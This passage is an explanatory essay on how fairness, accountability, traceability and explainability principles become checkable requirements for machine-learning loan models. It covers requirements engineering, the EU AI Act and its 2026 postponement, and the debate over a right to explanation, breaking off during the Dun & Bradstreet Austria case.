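# Fairness, Trust, Traceability and Explanation as Requirements for Machine Learning Systems

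## What responsible AI asks of a machine learning system

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence under principles such as fairness, accountability and explainability. Most work on responsible AI concerns machine learning systems, which are programs whose rules come from data about past cases instead of from a programmer. Banks use them to decide on credit, employers to sort job applications, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

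A principle such as "lending should be fair" is too vague for a lender to implement or an inspector to check. To have any force, it must become a requirement, meaning a statement of what a system must do or be, written so that someone can check whether the system meets it. People who agree about the principles often disagree about which requirement would protect the people affected by the decisions.

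### From past cases to a refused loan

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants will fail to repay. Its records show earlier borrowers' income, debts and payment history (the features) and whether each borrower repaid or defaulted (the label). A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that link the features to the label. It produces a model, in effect a formula that turns a new applicant's features into a number, the score. Ideally, the score equals the share of people with those features who default, so one in five applicants who score 0.2 would default. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn against reading the score as a fact about one person, because it describes a group of similar applicants and doesn't establish what any one of them will do.

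To use a risk score for decisions, the lender has to pick a threshold and refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above it. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a bank that earns $300 on a loan repaid and loses $700 on a default. (In the paper, a high score means a safe borrower; here it means high risk.) If an applicant's risk is p, the bank's expected gain is 300(1 − p) − 700p, which is above zero as long as p is below 0.3. A lender that faces these amounts and aims only to maximize profit will therefore refuse applicants whose risk is above 0.3. This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

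Statisticians call the outcome being predicted "positive" even when it is undesirable, as default is for a lender. A false positive is therefore an applicant who is refused a loan but would have repaid it, and a false negative is one who gets the loan and defaults. In hiring, the positive outcome is usually a good employee, so a good candidate who is turned away is a false negative. Raising the lender's threshold for refusal means approving more applicants, which reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this trade-off with a spam filter. A threshold can avoid both kinds of error only if the score completely separates repayers from defaulters, which is rare.

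Suppose the applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a trait such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law forbids discrimination. Lawyers call people who share such a trait a protected group. The share of a group that defaults is its base rate. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each group has 1,000 applicants and that the model gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.5, both accurate in both groups. More people in B than in A receive the higher score, perhaps because incomes in B are lower.

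| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| Score 0.1, loan granted | 750 | 500 |
| Granted, then default (false negatives) | 75 | 50 |
| Score 0.5, loan refused | 250 | 500 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false positives) | 125 | 250 |
| False positives as a share of all who would repay | 125 of 800 (16%) | 250 of 700 (36%) |
| False negatives as a share of all who would default | 75 of 200 (38%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |

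The lender applies one model and one threshold to everyone, and a score of 0.5 means the same thing in each group. But a person in group B who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as such a person in group A. The gap comes from the groups' different base rates. Barocas and colleagues point out that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates. Whether the gap is an injustice is a separate question, and researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for measuring it.

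A real lender could not draw up this table, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It sees its false negatives as bad debts but cannot identify its false positives. The base rates also depend on social conditions. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Barocas and colleagues argue that records of human behaviour almost always reflect past prejudice and inequality, and that "creditworthiness" is a construct lenders made for their own purposes, not a property that people have or lack. If lenders once gave people in B worse terms, those terms may have caused some of the defaults on file. Deleting the trait from the data does not help much, because many features that are each weakly linked to the trait can together reveal it. A model trained without the trait may make practically the same decisions.

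This is not an argument for returning loan decisions to a bank manager's intuition. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which automated underwriting of loans was more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting. But they are cautious about such comparisons because people also consider whether a factor ought to count. For example, younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason.

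### Four complaints about one refusal

The lender refused 250 people in group B who would have repaid. Each of them may have any of four complaints, which general talk of "ethical AI" tends not to distinguish.

She may want to know who is responsible for the decision. To her, that means a person or an office that can hear her case and reverse the refusal. The loan officer who signed the letter probably chose neither the data nor the threshold, and he has an interest in how much of the blame falls on him. The lender may have bought the model from another firm, and the two firms would then have to settle which faults each is responsible for. A regulator needs an identifiable party to whom it can address an order or a fine. Accountability is the relation in which one party must answer to another for its conduct and can face consequences.

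Her complaint may instead be about fairness, or justice, which concerns who bears the burdens and the errors. Her own file would not show the pattern in the table, but she can judge whether the lender's reasons had anything to do with repaying a loan. The loan officer sees a little more and may notice that two similar customers got different answers. Only the lender and the regulator can compare whole groups. The lender has mixed motives for doing so, because a comparison may expose it to a claim of discrimination and the remedy may cost it money.

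Trust concerns who relies on the system, and whether they should. It matters most to the loan officer, who accepts or overrides scores every day. He relies on the system too much if he follows a score of 0.5 for a customer whose new job is missing from the data, and too little if he overrides a score on a hunch to approve a friend. The lender risks its capital on the same scores. The applicant never chose to rely on the model, but she has to decide whether to accept a refusal or contest it. A regulator cares less about whether people trust the system than about what would justify that trust. Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a system or an organisation deserve trust. People may trust a system that lacks these qualities or fail to trust one that has them.

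Traceability means being able to reconstruct a decision afterwards. The applicant wants to know whether the lender had her income right. The loan officer may one day need to prove what he saw on the screen and what he did about it. The lender must be able to establish which version of the model produced the score, from which data, and who set the threshold at 0.3 and why. A regulator who wants to test any of the other three complaints will have trouble without such records. But even perfect records don't make a process fair or hold anyone accountable for it.

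### Where the principles came from

Two sets of official principles and one academic survey, all from 2019, put these notions in the form that much later work uses. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and sound data handling, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. An independent expert group appointed by the Commission presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Some of the requirements are too vague to check directly. Nobody can inspect a loan model for the well-being of society, for example, without first deciding what to measure. The group partly addressed this problem in July 2020 with a checklist, but developers and users of AI use it to assess themselves.

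The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) followed on 22 May 2019 with the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. Gasparotti (2019) compared the two documents in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* and found no major difference, except that the European one is clearer and more detailed. Neither is binding, though the EU later wrote part of their content into law in its AI Act.

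Under the OECD's principles, those who build and operate AI systems should give people harmed by an output, such as a refused applicant, the information they need to challenge it. They should also explain in plain terms the factors and logic behind a decision, but only "where feasible and useful".

The two documents place traceability differently. The European experts treated it as a means to transparency. The OECD first grouped it with robustness and safety, then moved it to accountability when it revised the principles in May 2024. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) identifies this as the main relocation in the new text. The placement matters because helping an engineer find a fault, helping an outsider understand the system, and helping an investigator establish who decided what require different records. An engineer's log for finding faults needs the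 model version and the input data, but not the name of the manager who chose 0.3, which an investigator would look for first.

In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications on making models understandable. They also set out the wider idea of responsible AI, which they defined as a methodology for using AI on a large scale in real organisations, with "fairness, model explainability and accountability at its core". They insisted that explainability is not enough by itself and that organisations must also attend to principles such as privacy and fairness.

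Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, as "the details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear" or easy for that audience to understand. In practice, the reasons come from people or from additional software that people have chosen. Anyone who calls a model explainable must therefore say to whom. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, as transparent, but accept that a lay audience may still need help understanding it. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, draw the same contrast between audiences within a bank, where executives want explanations to help them find defects in the credit system, while rejected applicants want to know why they were rejected and what they can do to qualify.

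Under this definition, an explainability requirement has to specify its audience. Checking the requirement then depends on whether that audience has understood the explanation, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit is hard to measure objectively. Two years later, Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, in *Explainable AI (XAI)* and still found no agreement on what "explainability" or "interpretability" means. Their own definition also includes the audience, and adds a need that the explanation should meet.

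### Which requirement does the protecting?

A lender can satisfy one requirement of responsible AI and fail the rest, although official lists of principles present them as complementary and the OECD asks readers to consider its five as a whole. The lender could tell every refused applicant, truthfully and plainly, that low income and high debt had put her score above the line, without changing the 36% in the table. It could adjust its thresholds until the two groups had equal error rates and give nobody a reason. It could also record every step without explaining its decisions or equalizing the error rates. The requirements can also conflict. Li and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may conflict with data privacy, and that pursuing fairness may make a system less accurate for some groups. It therefore matters which requirement is relied on for protection, and the field is divided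 on this.

Some people want the system's decisions explained, because a person who knows why a lender refused her a loan can correct a mistake, contest the refusal or change what stands in her way. Others want the model itself to be simple enough for a person to follow, so that nobody has to rely on a separate account of what it does. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues pass on guidance that favors such interpretable models where the task allows them. Others rely on measurement, and would have the lender compare its decisions and errors between groups of applicants and keep the differences within set limits, however the model works internally. Those who emphasize traceability would have the lender record how it built and used the system, so that an outsider can later trace a refusal back to the data, choices and people behind it.

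The remaining answer is that the institution using the model has to change, because the trouble lies mostly in that institution and in the society that supplied the data, rather than in the model. Barocas and colleagues partly support this view from within computer science. In their textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination*, they write that many interventions against unfairness are possible and necessary, but "only a small fraction of them translate to technical fixes".

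## How a principle becomes a requirement in engineering, law and standards

A lender has to write down whichever of these answers it prefers before anyone can check it. Software engineers do this through requirements engineering. The European Union does it through law, turning principles into the articles of a statute and then into technical standards. Neither route yet specifies how large a difference between groups of applicants a European lender may tolerate.

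### Four steps from a wish to a check

Requirements engineering means finding out what people need from a system, writing it down, and making sure the finished system delivers it. In *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023) trace it back about 45 years and argue that developers of responsible AI can use most of its methods with some adjustment.

The work begins with elicitation, in which engineers interview the people with a stake in the system, hold workshops with them and watch them work. For the loan model, these people include applicants, loan officers, the lender's lawyers and credit-risk staff, and the regulator. They will not all mean the same thing by "fair". An applicant may mean that nobody who would repay gets refused, while a risk manager may mean that one threshold applies to everyone. Engineers watch people work because their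 choices can differ from what they tell an interviewer. Observation also gives the engineers a baseline. If loan officers working by hand used to refuse half of the good applicants in group B, a model that refuses 36% of them is an improvement, though it may still be unacceptable.

Engineers next analyze these wishes, looking for conflicts between them and estimating what each would cost. Maalej and colleagues give examples common in AI projects. Extra explanation screens can make a system more cumbersome to use, and a neural network may classify more precisely than a decision tree but be harder to trace. Analysis can't remove such conflicts, so somebody with authority has to choose, and a good analysis records what each party gave up.

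The third step is specification, which means writing the requirement itself. Some requirements state what the system computes, such as a risk score for each application. Others, which engineers call non-functional or quality requirements, state how well or in what manner the system must work. These include fairness, security and explainability, and they are the hard ones to write. Maalej and colleagues suggest replacing "the system should be usable" with a time limit for a particular task, or a satisfaction score for a particular use.

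Finally, in verification, someone compares the system with the specification by running a test, taking a measurement or inspecting documents. Engineers distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether the specification captured what people needed. For example, a loan model can pass verification even if every applicant it refused would have objected to the requirement it was checked against.

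### Why machine learning strains the method

To keep minors from borrowing, a programmer writes a rule about age, and a tester can check it by reading the code or entering a few birth dates. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, call this way of working deductive: the developers state the requirement and translate it into code. Machine learning is inductive because the system's behaviour comes from training data. If the system treats good applicants from one group worse than good applicants from another, a tester can't find the cause by reading the program, because no programmer wrote that rule into it.

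Requirements must therefore also cover the data, which requirements engineers have traditionally treated as secondary. Maalej and colleagues want teams to decide who labels the data, which labelling errors are acceptable and what sample the system needs. A lender, for example, has to choose how to define default. Counting a single payment 30 days late as default produces more defaults than counting only unrecovered debts, and it may also change the difference in default rates between the groups.

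Another difficulty is that nobody knows how well a model will perform until someone has trained it. A lender can't promise in advance that its error rates will differ by no more than five percentage points, because it doesn't know whether it can achieve that at a price it would pay. Maalej and colleagues propose agreeing on broad levels instead of exact values, and raising them from one release to the next. In their example, the first release must reach a precision (the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly) between 80% and 89.9%, and the second must exceed 90%. This approach is sensible for accuracy but awkward for fairness, because the first year's applicants would bear the larger gap in error rates. Maalej and colleagues leave open which levels are reasonable for which qualities.

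An accuracy requirement has little value unless it names the conditions under which the accuracy must hold, because a model that passed its tests may still fail in use. Maalej and colleagues describe a study by Beede and others of a Google model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The model had been highly accurate in the laboratory, but in Thai hospitals about 20% of the images fell short of the quality its developers had assumed in training and evaluation. Accuracy dropped, and the system disrupted the nurses' work.

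People also tend to leave quality goals unstated. When asked how accurate a classifier should be, they often answer that more is better. That may be enough for a research competition, but it sets no threshold that a system could fail to meet. Fairness is even harder to specify because people disagree on moral grounds about what it means, and more careful measurement won't resolve that disagreement.

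Giving engineers a vocabulary for a principle may help them turn it into concrete requirements. In an experiment by Pham and others, which Maalej and colleagues describe, people who were introduced to a vocabulary of sustainability during elicitation produced more concrete sustainability requirements than a control group. Maalej and colleagues suggest doing the same for fairness by breaking it down into, for example, gender, ethnic and professional fairness. This would take little effort to try, but the experiment tested only sustainability.

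### Making "the loan system shall be fair" checkable

A lender could turn the sentence into the following requirement. The figures continue the earlier example, where among people who would repay, the lender refuses 16% in group A and 36% in group B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Equal-treatment law; complaints from refused applicants in group B |
| Population | Everyone in groups A and B who completes an application for a personal loan |
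| Measure | Refused applicants who would have repaid, as a share of all who would repay; difference between the groups |
| Limit | At most 5 percentage points, without raising the share in either group |
| Evidence | Each year, grant loans to a random tenth of those the model would refuse, and count defaults after 12 months |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending, who can change the threshold or withdraw the model |
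| Review date | Every 12 months, and before any retrained model goes into use |

Each entry rules out alternatives that somebody might have preferred. The source determines how firm the requirement is. When profits fall, the board may relax a requirement that comes from the lender's own policy, but not one that comes from law.

The population leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Comparing only two groups can also hide a worse result for a smaller one, such as older women within group B. And the lender must know who belongs to which group, which may mean collecting data on ethnic origin that it would otherwise avoid. (EU law now allows this for detecting bias, exceptionally and under strict safeguards.)

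The choice of measure matters most, because it can decide the result before anyone runs a test. The lender's model, with the same threshold throughout, fails on two measures and passes on a third. It refuses 25% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 25 points. Among people who would repay, the gap in refusals is 20 points. Among those who receive loans, 10% default in each group, so there is no gap.

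Somebody has to choose the five-point limit, because no calculation produces it, and meeting it costs money. A loan to an applicant with a score of 0.5 loses the lender $200 on average (half of $300 gained, less half of $700 lost). To reduce the gap to five points by lending more in group B, the lender would have to approve 212 of the 500 people it now refuses there, at an expected cost of $42,400. It would be cheaper to refuse another 135 safe applicants in group A. They would have brought in $200 each on average, so refusing them costs only $27,000, but it helps nobody in group B. The second half of the limit is meant to forbid this. Even lending more in group B means approving some people there while refusing people in A with the same score, which may itself conflict with equal-treatment law.

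A lender can get direct evidence about refused applicants only by lending to some of them. In the example, lending to a random tenth would mean 75 loans and an expected loss of $15,000, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they can't repay. Because the sample is so small, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about eight points. The sample could therefore show that a gap of 20 points breaks the limit, but not that a gap of four points is within it. The lender could pay for a larger sample. It could instead compare refusal rates, which costs almost nothing but ignores who would have repaid, and this difference in cost may well decide which measure a lender adopts.

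The owner of a requirement must be able to act on a bad result. A loan officer can't change the threshold, and a lender that bought its model may not be able to retrain it, so its contract with the seller then has to divide the duty between them. Since repayment takes a year to observe, the first review of results can't happen until at least a year after the first loans, and the lender needs another check that gives results sooner.

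### What studies of practice found

Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues aimed to map the research on requirements engineering for AI published between 2010 and July 2023. Their search returned 1,790 papers, or 795 after they removed duplicates. Three researchers screened these independently and kept 93, and a search through references brought the total to 126. Earlier reviews had found between 27 and 35 studies each.

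Most of the 126 papers concern the early steps, elicitation and analysis. Yet the most common difficulties that Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found in them were specification (writing the requirement down), explainability, and the distance between machine learning engineers and the people who use their systems. The search looked for the word "requirement" or "requirements" in titles, so the review reflects what one research community has studied and will have missed much of the work on measuring fairness, where that word is rare.

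Studies that asked practitioners directly reached similar conclusions. Maalej and colleagues cite a survey of 278 practitioners by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, who attributed most engineering difficulties in machine learning projects to a poor understanding of customers or to excessive expectations. They also cite Wan and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners. Most insisted that requirements for machine learning differ from those for other software, and the interviewees described them as less certain, with goals as abstract as "to predict something". Both studies record what practitioners believe about their projects without testing whether better requirements would have produced better systems.

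Writers on the subject often cite failure rates to show what is at stake, but these figures deserve some suspicion. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues repeat an estimate that 87% of AI projects never reach production, while Maalej and colleagues repeat an estimate from the consultancy Gartner that 53% of prototypes reach it. The two estimates are unlikely to both be right if they measure the same thing, and neither shows how many failures were caused by bad requirements.

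Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues report that data scientists have taken over specifying high-level requirements in machine learning projects, which can lead them to put data quality before stakeholders' needs. At the lender, the five-point limit might then come from the analyst who trained the model, because nobody else chose one. Nahar and colleagues studied several organisations and recommend that product teams include data scientists when negotiating requirements, so that nobody promises what a model can't deliver.

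This evidence all dates from 2023 or earlier and mostly concerns teams that built their own models. A lender that now builds on a general-purpose model from another company knows less about the training data and has less control over it, which probably makes requirements harder to specify.

Maalej and colleagues also observe that companies often skip requirements work unless a contract or compliance rule requires it, as in aerospace. If they are right, the law matters, apart from any penalties, because it leads companies to do requirements work they might otherwise skip.

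### The legal chain in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as generators of synthetic images, and leaves most of the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, or because it serves a use listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that credit assessment is among the listed uses.

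Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and then markets it or puts it into service. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system:

- Article 9: a system for managing risks
- Article 10: the quality and governance of data
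- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: record-keeping through automatic logs
- Article 13: transparency and instructions for deployers
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Several of the seven requirements in the 2019 European guidelines appear in this group of articles. Neither fairness nor the well-being of society and the environment has its own article in the group. Fairness is addressed mainly through the duty in Article 10 to look for and correct bias. An individual's right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside the group.

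These articles are still too general to test, since "appropriate" accuracy can be read in many ways. Harmonised standards, a type of European technical standard, therefore translate the legal requirements into specifications. The European Commission requests these standards, and the European standards organisations write them. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft the standards. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

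Because of that reference, a high-risk system that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to meet whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers, as the European Commission explained in its request for the standards. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not meet those requirements. Providers may ignore the standards, but then they must show by other means that they comply.

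The chain ends in a test or a document. For the lender, it might run from the principle of non-discrimination to Article 10, then to the standard on datasets, and then to a report on bias in the model's technical file. The requirement in the table above could supply that report's content, but Article 10 gives no percentage, so the lender would still have to choose the figure of five points and defend it. The lender would also judge the result itself, because biometric systems are the only use listed in Annex III that currently involves an outside assessment body.

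The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. By October 2026 only one had been published, and the others were still in development. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month, CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026.

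The quality management standard arrived first, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants to test a model. Quality management falls under Article 17, outside the group of Articles 9 to 15, and concerns how a provider organises its work. A lender can therefore have an exemplary quality management system and still refuse 36% of the good applicants in group B.

Important choices therefore rest with committees that few people can observe. In an inquiry, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission about its role in reviewing the standards and about how transparent and inclusive the process was. She then called on the Commission to make the process more open, as announced on 27 November 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

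### The delay of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council agreed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, postponements of sixteen and twelve months respectively.

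A second provision may matter more to a lender. If its system is on the market or in service before the new date, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A private lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the requirements for years. Loan models need regular retraining, so this depends largely on whether retraining on new records counts as a significant design change. The recital that explains the provision doesn't mention retraining.

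The amendment also softened a requirement about staff knowledge. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. In principle, an inspector could once have asked whether the staff understood the system, whereas a record of training sessions may now be enough to comply.

### Who should bear the cost of late standards?

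Parliament and the Council justified the delay by pointing out that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems were all late. They said this had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, though the recitals give no figure for it. They argued that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, and maintained that the changes would not lower the level of protection.

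In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment postponed the deadline without fixing the Act's design. The standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, so a standard that works in healthcare may be nearly meaningless in law enforcement. Few bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline comes. In the meantime, uncertainty favours firms with "enough lawyers, money and time". Raposo does praise one change, a new ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, because it fixes a specific problem.

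Most of these examples show that the law is unclear or badly coordinated, not that its duties are excessive. Good standards and guidance could make the law clearer without removing any duties. Showing that the duties are excessive would require an estimate of what they cost a provider who understands them, which Raposo does not give. The point about breadth is stronger and bears directly on fairness. Writers of a single standard for hospitals, police forces and banks can hardly set a limit on the gap in loan refusals between groups, so they are likely to prescribe a procedure for choosing a limit.

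Opponents of the delay agreed that the standards were late but drew the opposite conclusion. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis by nine organisations, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights. In their view, the Commission should have supplied guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law. Employers, public services and police forces already use such systems, so the delay leaves people without the promised safeguards for longer. The organisations also say the process rested on weak evidence and lacked a proper impact assessment. They warn that if lawmakers reopen a statute before it applies, companies can treat its implementation as a second chance to weaken it.

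Some of this opposition predates the final text. When the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews (2025) that it amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Another group complained in the same report that the proposal did too little, for instance by leaving the computing threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models unchanged.

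Both sides agree that the standards were late, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences. Under the original date, providers would have had to prove compliance article by article without a standard to rely on, which would have been hardest for small firms. The delay means that the people these systems judge have to wait for the added protections. A refused applicant can still rely on equal-treatment and data protection law, but the duties to document, log and test the model would have made her claim easier to prove. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on whether the remaining standards arrive before December 2027, because the new dates apply even if they don't.

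Simpler rules might also help the applicant, though the debate is mostly about how they would help companies. The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, argues that when only well-resourced actors can navigate a system of oversight, the people most affected may be the least able to challenge it.

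## The view that people must be given an explanation of the decision

Some people treat explanation as the first safeguard because a refused applicant can do little about a decision until she knows what counted against her. A lender may test its model for bias and keep careful records, but the applicant sees neither, whereas the lender can include an explanation in the refusal letter. She also knows her circumstances better than an inspector does and has a stronger motive to look for a mistake. A regulator can inspect only a small share of a lender's files, but every refused applicant who learns the reasons can check her own case.

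### Four grounds for an explanation

One reason to give people an explanation is respect. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) describe the right to explanation as a moral right before it is a legal one, and say that human beings deserve an explanation when a choice affects them significantly and they don't understand it. A lender that refuses a loan would then owe the applicant its reasons even if the refusal were correct and final. But respect alone doesn't determine what the refusal letter must contain, so a courteous but vague letter might seem to be enough.

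An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs more detail. If the lender recorded her yearly income as €12,000 when it is €21,000, she may not think to correct the figure unless she learns that it mattered. She may also suspect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, points out that opaque decisions make it hard for people to tell whether they suffered discrimination.

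An explanation can also help a loan applicant decide what to do next, such as paying off a credit card or waiting until she has been in her new job for a year. This helps only if she can change the factor that counted against her and the lender still applies the same rule when she reapplies. Lenders may object that some applicants will use the explanation to improve their scores without becoming safer borrowers.

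Finally, an explanation may let people check whether the decision has a good basis. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that neither respect nor guidance fully answers the concerns about automated decisions, because a decision can be politely explained and still be indefensible. They distinguish two obstacles to checking a decision's basis. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow how it works even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but the rules rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition.

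Suppose the lender's model assigns a higher risk to applicants who fill in the form in capital letters, because such applicants defaulted more often in the past. The lender can describe this rule in one sentence, so it isn't inscrutable, but a reader still can't tell whether it is reasonable. Selbst and Barocas observe that people usually judge such rules by intuition, which can identify plainly good or bad rules but fails on those that are "not obviously right or wrong, but simply strange". Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds such strange patterns. Selbst and Barocas therefore consider explanations necessary but not sufficient, and want the lender to account for how it developed the model as well.

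Each of these purposes requires a different letter. To correct an error, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used. To plan her next application, she needs to know what change would be enough for approval. To judge whether the rule is reasonable, she or someone acting for her needs the rule and the evidence for it. She may have no other use for either.

### Whether the applicant has a right to it

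In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that the lender owes people an explanation, not just that an explanation would be useful. She starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

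Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to those who make the rules, to plan one's conduct around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. They couldn't show that the city had made a mistake or learn what they should have done differently.

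Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't reasonably avoid, so a friend who refuses to lend money owes no explanation. Lenders fit this description fairly well, since few people can buy a home without credit. The argument also covers decisions made without computers, so a bank manager who applied unwritten rules would owe the same explanation.

Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to give both a causal explanation, which states the rules and facts that produced the decision, and a normative one, which states the reasons in favor of those rules. Because many people couldn't use this information on their own, she proposes that experts provide it for free. Without such help, educated applicants with time to spare would benefit most from a right to explanation.

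Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) oppose her view in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that there is no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The rights they reject include a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. According to MINT Research's summary of the paper, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important functions, but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

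The claim that explanation is unnecessary directly challenges Vredenburgh's second condition. If an independent appeals office re-examined every refusal and corrected the errors, applicants might get the right result without learning any reasons. But they still wouldn't know how to qualify next time, so the office could replace only part of what an explanation provides. It would also have to review every refusal automatically, because applicants who don't know the reasons can't judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

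### From credit notices to the GDPR

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused credit applicants in the United States to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But it may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against her. She can use such a notice to correct a wrong fact, but it gives her little help in planning what to do next. Selbst and Barocas include this Act among the laws that deal almost entirely with inscrutability, so a lender can comply with it even when nobody can tell whether the lender's rules are defensible.

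In the EU, the main source of a right to explanation has been the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, she can give her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't legally binding by itself.

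Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. Babic and Cohen (2024) note that Goodman and Flaxman read the phrase about the logic involved as a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected that reading in a 2017 article in *International Data Privacy Law*. They argued that the GDPR created only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, and did not entitle anyone to the reasons for a particular decision after the fact.

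A global explanation describes how a model treats everyone, for example that income carries half of the weight, while a local explanation covers one case, in which a missed payment may have been decisive even though payment history usually counts for less. A refused applicant learns almost nothing about her own refusal from a global explanation. Yet Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required only the aggregate weights, and an Austrian court that took a similar position.

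### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

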